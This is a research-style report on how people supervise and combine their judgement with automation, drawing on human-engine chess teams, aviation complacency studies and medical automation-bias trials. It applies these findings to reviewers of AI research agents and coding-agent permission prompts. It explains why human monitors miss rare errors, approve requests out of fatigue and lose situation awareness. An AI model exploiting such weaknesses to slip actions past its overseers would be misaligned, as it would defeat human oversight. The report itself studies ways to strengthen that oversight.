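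This became much harder with the new engines. In the world final, Edwards had a four-step plan to force one of Black's pawns down the board and then attack on the other side. The second step alone took dozens of moves. He believed he could also force the next pawn move, but it would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew. Edwards thinks long plans like this, in positions with locked pawns, may be the main hope left for people. He won the title with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. By comparison, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses.

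### Why nearly every game ends in a draw

Losses became rarer in the world championship finals of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF). In the 2009 final, the two lowest-placed players lost 14 games, three of them by default, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. In the final that started in 2015, the last-placed player lost three of 16 games and drew the rest, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. For the final that began in 2022, a commenter in the Lichess discussion *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games. This is consistent with the list of champions, which shows ten players sharing the title. The commenter concludes that people no longer affect high-level engine play.

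The draws alone do not establish that. Chess appears to be a draw with good play by both sides, so once both players avoid serious mistakes, playing even better doesn't win more games. Another contributor to the discussion explains that developers now test new versions of Stockfish from openings in which one side already has a large advantage, because games from balanced openings no longer show their improvement. Draws could hide a person's improvement to a team's moves in the same way.

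The finals have the same weakness as the match in León. Every entrant is a person with an engine, so if each person adds about the same amount, the contributions cancel out. A proper test would enter engines alone against teams with equal hardware, preferably from unbalanced openings. One contributor suggests the simpler test of joining a correspondence event and playing whatever Stockfish recommends after three minutes. The contributor expects this to draw every game but knows of nobody who has tried it.

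The little evidence from recent decisive games reflects poorly on the human players. Besides the clerical error in Edwards's favour, the discussion covers a loss in which a player chose a move that even a weak engine rejects at once. It also covers the only decisive game among 137 in the 2024 Candidates event, where the loser's move was not among the engine's first five suggestions. Some contributors still think human guidance is essential in the opening, where engines cannot calculate far enough.

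### A simulated team

In a simulation, Shoresh and Loewenstein compared a team with each of its members playing alone against the same opponent. Maia filled the human role. It is a program trained only on human games to play as people do, at about the level of a strong club player (1900). Its partner was Leela, an engine trained only by playing against itself. Neither could search ahead. The opponent was a weak setting of Stockfish.

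Each game went as follows:

1. Maia and Leela each proposed a move.
2. If they agreed, the team played that move.
3. If they disagreed, a selector chose between the two proposals.
4. The opponent replied, and the procedure repeated until the game ended.

The selector does the routing described in the previous section. The researchers tested each selector in 1,000 games, playing each of 500 openings with both colours. The score is the share of available points, so 0.5 means an even match.

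| Player or selector | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team with an expert selector, at its best setting | 0.50 |
| Team with a trained selector | 0.54 |
| Team with a near-perfect selector | 0.80 |

Choosing one of the two moves at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's. All three selectors in the table beat both, so the team achieved complementarity.

The expert selector was a much stronger version of Stockfish, which rated both proposed moves and chose the one it rated higher. On its own, it would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent. Its skill helped the team surprisingly little, and increasing its search depth soon stopped making much difference, probably because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A move that wins only if an expert follows it up may be a poor choice for a team of two weaker players.

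The trained selector saw the position but not the proposed moves. To train it, the researchers took positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed and played each game out twice, once from each proposal, with the current selector choosing between the partners for the remaining moves. They used the results to train the next version of the selector and repeated the process. It learned which partner to choose in which kind of position. It had also learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack, but the researchers found no sign that it predicted the partners' moves. They also could not turn what it had learned into a simple rule. When they trained a weighted sum of familiar features, such as the number of pieces and king safety, it always chose the same partner.

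The near-perfect selector tried both proposals against an exact copy of the opponent and chose the one that led to the better result. Nobody can do that in a real game, so 0.80 is not a realistic target, but it shows that good moves were often available and that the practical selectors missed many of them.

The researchers then made the partners unequal by pairing the same Maia with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, and strengthened the opponent to match. The expert and the trained selector still improved on Leela alone when the gap was smallest, but not at the two larger gaps. The near-perfect selector continued to gain a good deal, although it rarely chose Maia's move. Maia could still improve the team's play, but only in a few important positions that the practical selectors could not recognise.

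No people took part in this experiment, and Maia matches only a little over half of human moves. The selector also had to accept one of two finished proposals. It couldn't get a deeper analysis, bring in another engine or prepare an opening, which is how Cramton and Stephen worked. The simulation therefore tests whether a weaker partner stays useful when the selector can only choose between single answers, and in very unequal teams the weaker partner did not.

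### What chess predicts for research

Chess is unusually easy for a machine to take over because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Krakowski and colleagues expect people to keep a role for longer where goals conflict or change. In research, people also choose which questions are worth asking, a decision chess players never face. Events in research may still follow a similar order to those in chess, because comparing tools and directing an analysis remained useful there after most human judgements of single moves had lost their value. Later, the gain from that work also became hard to detect.

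The chess evidence therefore predicts that people in alignment research will move from judging individual results to choosing tools and directions, and that this contribution will then shrink too as the models improve.

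## Aviation: watching a system that rarely fails

Airline pilots and plant operators now supervise automation that works correctly on almost every flight or shift. They have to notice the rare occasion when it doesn't, and then take over, whereas a chess player with an engine still has to choose a move every few minutes. Someone who reviews the output of a reliable AI agent is in much the same position as the pilots and operators.

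### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this job is harder than it looks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks.
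2. Two of the remaining tasks are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it fails.
3. People are bad at this kind of checking. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.
4. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails.
5. The operator often can't tell whether the machine is right. It is there because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.
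6. Taking over requires a picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine must act on very little information.
7. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong. It therefore demands more skill than ordinary operation, from a person whose skills have faded through lack of use.

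Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training that person.

Some of this depends on time pressure. Bainbridge thought that people who are not in a hurry can be impressive problem solvers, and a researcher reading a finished study has hours or days where a pilot may have seconds. But more time doesn't remove the problems of paying attention and judging a more capable machine. Paperwork doesn't solve them either. Plants used to make operators keep a log so that they would look at the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer could fill in a checklist the same way.

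Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Arye Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### An experiment on complacency

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people watch an automatic system while busy with other tasks. They ran two experiments with 40 participants, using a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine handled the engine gauges. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to spot themselves.

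The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it caught. For some participants, reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% throughout. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose routine's reliability kept changing.

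When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the automation was. So the failures were visible, and participants who had other work missed them because they had stopped checking the gauges often enough. A researcher who supervises several agents while writing a paper is in the same, more dangerous situation.

The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and one of the constant routines missed nearly half of all malfunctions. It therefore does not show that people check a more reliable machine less. Failures were also far more frequent than in real life, as is usual in simulators.

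Better evidence on rarity comes from visual search, where no automation is involved. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, because people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner.

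### Stages of automation and loss of situation awareness

How much a person loses track also depends on which part of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, and a designer can automate each one to a different degree. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Stage | In a cockpit | In a research project |
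|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors pick up nearby aircraft | An agent collects the logs of a training run |
| Analysing information | The system works out that two paths will cross | The agent plots the results and flags an anomaly |
| Choosing an action | The system tells the pilot to climb | The agent proposes the next experiment |
| Carrying out the action | The autopilot climbs | The agent starts the experiment |

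Mica Endsley's widely used definition of situation awareness has three parts: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. One way to measure it is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens, and ask the participant about the state of the system.

In Endsley and Kiris's 1995 study of the "out-of-the-loop" problem, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) helped people choose a route in a navigation task, and then failed. The amount of control left to the person varied. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. The most likely cause of the loss was the change from active to passive processing, since people who are given a finished route can accept it without connecting the facts they would need to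 work it out themselves.

This would mean that showing reviewers more information is not enough. Even if an agent documents every step of its work, the reviewer may understand the study less well than someone who had to decide what to do at each step. The National Academies committee says that a more transparent system helps only once the person is paying attention to it. Researchers usually give agents only high-level goals, and the committee warns that people who instruct a system this way may become less likely to notice when they need to step in.

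### What 18 experiments found about more and less automation

Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis that the committee relies on. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage or covered later stages as well.

The original papers seldom reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if every increase in automation went with a higher result, −1 if every increase went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no relation.

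| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked but did harm once it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. Onnasch and colleagues found no medium degree of automation that avoided the trade-off.

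The trade-off seemed to be much steeper where the machine goes from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the current situation. They advise leaving people some part in decisions wherever failing to take over from the machine would have serious consequences.

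The boundary is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The figure of −0.90 appears to be the average of only two experiments, both by members of the same team, and the researchers looked for the boundary after seeing the data. Tau also measures only how consistently people performed worse, not how much worse they performed. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings carry over to complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can deduce how people will perform in a control room from results on simpler tasks. They prefer to study the complex setting directly and draw design principles from what they find. The trade-off did not appear in their own experiments with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Professional operators train for breakdowns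 and work in crews, which may protect them. Alignment researchers who review agents have the expertise, but most have had no comparable training in taking over from a machine.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report on the crash in 2012.

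The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, and the captain had left the cockpit for a rest. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent readings, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The two co-pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

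The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. A stall warning sounded without a break for 54 seconds. It later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were in a stall and so never tried to recover. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there.

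This accident fits Bainbridge's account of the takeover. Two pilots who had been watching a stable flight suddenly needed an accurate picture of a confusing situation, and the instruments gave them contradictory information. Complacency in the narrow sense does not explain the accident, because the pilots noticed that the automation had stopped. In earlier incidents that the BEA examined, other crews lost their speed readings in the same way and kept control, so the accident was not inevitable.

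### When checking less makes sense

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers diagnosed complacency. Nobody can look at everything at once, so a sensible operator looks most often at whatever is most likely to need attention. A system that almost never fails deserves only an occasional look, and even an operator who follows the best possible schedule will miss some failures between looks. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often than that.

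A simple formula makes the point. Let *e* be the share of outputs that contain an error, *d* the share of these errors that a check finds, *L* the cost of missing one, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking an output is worthwhile if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error adds five hours of work later. If one output in ten contains an error, a check saves 24 minutes of later work on average, well over the ten it takes. If one in a hundred does, a check saves only 2.4 minutes, and a busy person should stop checking every output. But if a missed error adds 50 hours, a check saves 24 minutes even at the lower error rate.

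Researchers have answered the objection by doing what Moray and Inagaki asked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best division did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less well, by the model's measure, than people in the other conditions.

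In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated plant with a program that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many of these each participant looked up. Participants often looked up too few, and those who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

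So people sometimes check less than they should, although counting the failures they miss makes the problem look bigger than it is. Also, the person who decides whether to check usually has to spend the time and effort, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a missed error. Better attention wouldn't solve this problem, because a researcher with a deadline can check as much as makes sense for their own project and still check less than would be best for everyone affected.

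### Fewer accidents, and a smaller share caught

Flying became much safer as cockpits became much more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, a nearly fortyfold improvement. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also improved, so automation doesn't account for all of this gain. But if people's failings as monitors had cancelled out the benefits of automation, safety would have improved less.

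More reliable systems can make people worse at catching errors and still leave fewer errors uncaught. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, and its error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Its reviewers grow complacent, and the share of errors they catch falls from 80% to 40%. The number of uncaught errors still falls from 20 to 6.

| | Less reliable agent | More reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with errors | 100 | 10 |
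| Errors that reviewers catch | 80 | 4 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 20 | 6 |

Missed errors fall from 2% of outputs to 0.6%, although reviewers are now half as likely to catch an error. Even if they stopped reviewing, only 1% of outputs would contain a missed error, half as many as before.

Complacency still tripled the number of errors the reviewers missed. They missed six, and would have missed only two had they stayed as alert as they were at the start. Four more missed errors matter little if each wastes an afternoon, but they are serious if a single one could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

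The calculation also leaves out the volume of output and the kind of errors that remain, both of which could make matters worse. If the better agent produces 10,000 outputs in the time the old one took for 1,000, reviewers miss 60 errors instead of 20. The remaining errors also may not be a random selection of the old ones. A developer who has removed the obvious errors is left with the subtle ones, which may be harder to find and could do more harm.

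### Remedies that researchers have tested

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a similar idea in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using much the same flight simulation as the complacency experiment. During the first 40 minutes, all groups caught few of the automation's failures. Some participants then had to watch the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used the automation throughout. The results were similar whether everyone got the ten minutes or only those who had been doing badly.

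The National Academies committee lists further studies in which periods of manual work reduced workload, kept people more engaged and preserved their skills. But in an experiment by David Kaber and Endsley, which the committee also cites, the time people spent with and without automation mainly affected their workload, while their situation awareness depended mainly on how much the system did when it was running. A reviewer who runs one experiment by hand every month may stay alert without understanding the agent's other experiments any better.

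Letting people choose when to take control seems to work better than letting the system choose, because people can then prepare for the change. But few studies have compared the two, and people may be too busy to make the switch when it is most needed.

Training with real failures is the other remedy with experimental support. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, some participants saw the diagnosis program make mistakes during training, while the others only heard that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, though still not completely.

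An organisation might slip deliberate errors into an agent's work to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. This objection is weaker if reviewers know that someone other than the agent adds the errors and removes them afterwards. Planted errors would also let the organisation directly measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it otherwise couldn't do.

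Bainbridge preferred to change the machine, arguing that an automatic system should fail obviously instead of compensating for a growing problem, which hides it until it is out of control. If people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. Developers of research agents face the same trade-off, because an agent that works overnight at full speed leaves a long record from which its reviewer has to reconstruct what it did.

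### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents have given many people a monitoring job of this kind. By default, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code asks for permission before running most commands or changing a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and names fatigue as a problem, since people who approve request after request stop paying close attention to them.

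The approval rate cannot show how many harmful requests people miss. If one request in a hundred is harmful, users who refuse 7% of requests may be refusing all of the harmful ones or none. Attentive users of a good agent would also approve most requests. To measure complacency, researchers would need to know what share of harmful requests people refuse, and how this changes as harmful requests become rarer.

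Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. The figures don't show whether this is a better use of attention, in line with Moray and Inagaki's argument, or whether users now notice only the problems that are easy to see.

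In the new mode, a separate model, rather than the user, screens the agent's actions. This relieves people of a task they do badly, but it again raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm has stopped working.

### The prediction for reviewers

People in these studies monitored worst under conditions that are common in work with research agents. Errors are rare, the reviewer has other work to do, and the reviewer is less informed because the agent has already made most of the choices. The research therefore predicts that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as agents become more reliable, even if the total number of missed errors falls.

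## Medicine: judging with a machine's advice in view

Unlike a pilot monitoring an autopilot, a doctor who gets a program's advice still decides every case. Medical researchers have studied this arrangement in many experiments, some with deliberately wrong advice, and in a screening trial with more than 100,000 women.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's recommendation without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

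Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both in a simple flight simulation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the simulation in detail. Eighty students had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

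The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The last figure for wrong instructions follows from the other scores, since people without the aid received no instructions.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
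| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid followed almost four of the six wrong instructions on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one person followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Over all 100 events, people with the aid still did better than people without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid did better, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed. If people had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five.

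On average, the participants estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

### Computer-aided mammography

Radiologists were among the first doctors to work with such an aid every day. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, or breast X-rays. The radiologist looks at the image, then at the marks, and decides whether the woman needs further tests.

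Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 43 US screening facilities in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007). Seven began using computer-aided detection between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists then correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. The share of cancers they found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

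In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Constance Lehman and colleagues examined more than 600,000 digital mammograms from a later period, 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the program and 87.3% without it, and they cleared healthy women equally often. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the program were less likely to detect a cancer when they had it.

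These are field data, so facilities or patients may have differed in other ways. An experiment at City University London in 2004 suggests that omission errors are one cause. Twenty film readers judged a set of mammograms with the program's output, and 19 others judged the same set without it. The set contained an unusually large number of cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly, and the readers with the program did clearly worse on these. They apparently took the absence of a mark as a sign that the woman was healthy.

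### Deliberately wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) used a fictitious AI system to test commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

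| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the readers. The table compares good advice with bad advice, and nobody read the images without advice, so the drop is larger than the harm bad advice does relative to reading unaided. A real product would also be unlikely to get its first ten answers right and then 30% of the rest wrong.

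*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the false marking. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without it. Each group had only three readers, so this does not establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and the experts in Dratsch's study were susceptible to it.

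### A better AI that did not help

People can waste a machine's advice in ways other than following it too readily. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI had access only to the X-rays. Most of the conditions being judged have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

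The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

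### How to combine two opinions

To see what went wrong, it helps to know how someone should combine two opinions. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 90% means odds of 9. A new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among patients with the disease than among patients without it:

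odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the odds that a patient has it are 1/9. A shadow on the X-ray that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it raises the odds to 1, or a probability of 50%.

An AI's opinion also has a likelihood ratio, but the doctor has already used some of the evidence behind it. The correct ratio therefore compares only patients who look the same to the doctor:

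combined odds = doctor's odds × (share of such patients with the disease whom the AI flags ÷ share of such patients without it whom the AI flags)

The doctor can use the AI's general likelihood ratio only if the AI's opinion is independent of the shadow. That is, among patients with the disease, the AI must flag those with a shadow as often as those without one, and the same must be true among patients without the disease.

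In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have pneumonia. The doctor sees a suspicious shadow in 90 of them and in 90 of the 900 others. The AI also flags 90 patients in each group, so it is as accurate as the doctor, and both the shadow and the flag have a general likelihood ratio of 9. For one patient, the doctor sees a shadow and the AI raises a flag.

| Patients who remain | With pneumonia | Without | Probability of pneumonia |
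|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The doctor sees a shadow | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| The AI also flags them, if it is independent | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| The AI also flags them, if the same scars mislead both | 81 | 54 | 60% |

A doctor who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the odds by 9 a second time and becomes 90% sure. But the AI examined the same X-ray, and old scars that look like pneumonia can mislead both of them. If the AI flags 54 of the 90 healthy patients with a shadow, the correct likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5, and the probability is only 60%. The doctor is then wrong about four in ten such patients, rather than the expected one in ten. The doctor would have been right to be 90% sure if the second opinion had come from a blood test that was as accurate as the AI but had false alarms unrelated to scars.

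Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their radiologists had combined the evidence, using this equation:

log of final odds = *v* × log of own odds + *w* × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

Someone who combines opinions correctly has *v* and *w* equal to 1 and uses the likelihood ratio for similar patients. In the model that fitted best, radiologists used the general ratio, as if the AI's opinion were independent. They also gave the AI's opinion too little weight, with *w* at 0.26 and *v* at 0.88.

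In the pneumonia example these two mistakes nearly cancel, because a doctor with such weights would end up at 64%, but elsewhere they do not. Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, a radiologist estimates a 60% chance from this patient's X-ray, and the AI gives 30%. If the AI usually gives much higher figures for X-rays as suspicious as this one, its 30% is evidence against disease, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent would raise it, because 30% is higher than the average patient's 20%. Giving the AI less weight would make this mistake smaller, but the adjustment would still be in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent led to an adjustment in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases.

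A doctor whose reading matches the AI's can also become more confident without looking at the evidence again. In a 2026 mammography study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes kept their reading but changed how confident they were in it. They mostly said this was because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

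### Dividing the cases instead

If people are bad at combining a machine's opinion with their own, an organisation can let either the person or the machine decide each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases, given how the radiologists actually behaved and what their time cost. The AI alone decided cases where it was confident, radiologists without AI decided most of the others, and few cases went to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Even when the calculation treated a missed disease as extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only about half of the cases. If they had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to radiologists with AI.

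The AI in this study was an image classifier from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for generative AI. They also calculated how their arrangement would perform but did not test it in practice.

The MASAI trial tested a related division of labour on real patients in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination.

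Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the new procedure cut the reading workload by 44%, to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, and found 29% more cancers. For the final results, published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. Some of these are cancers the readers missed.

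| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if its rate of interval cancers was less than 20% higher than the standard rate. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers. The higher sensitivity is better evidence of an improvement, although it may overstate the benefit to women, because screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, and these also raise sensitivity.

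MASAI does not isolate the effect of sorting, because the AI also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, as the older programs did, and no group had the sorting without the marks. Modern AI is also much better than the programs of 1998. But sorting could plausibly help in its own right, because it gives the riskiest images a second reader and concentrates cancers in the pile that two people read. People search more carefully when targets are common, so this should help those two readers stay alert, though the single reader of the low-risk pile may become less attentive.

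### Doctors with language models

Language models extended this kind of advice from images to whole cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning or save them time. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only their usual sources.

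*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials that found more benefit for physicians, but physicians with AI still did not outperform the AI alone in either trial. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on how to treat patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

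*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show why. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded an answer, saw a language model's answer with excerpts from the medical texts it cited, and could then change their own. The paper's counts let us calculate results separately for the questions the model got right and those it got wrong.

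| | Answers | Physicians correct before | Physicians correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Model wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

The model alone was right 87.5% of the time. Physicians gained almost 12 percentage points from its advice but still finished five points below it. In the terms of the routing calculation, opportunity (only the physician was right) was 6.5%, or 48 answers, and override risk (only the model was right) was 23%, or 171 answers. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 opportunity cases but rejected the model's correct answer in 61 of the 171 override-risk cases. Perfect routing would have reached 94%.

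Physicians also rated whether the cited texts supported the model's answer. When their initial answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no text supported the model, but in only eight of 23 if they thought at least one did. A text on the right topic can seem to support an answer that it doesn't support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so harder questions might explain part of the difference. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

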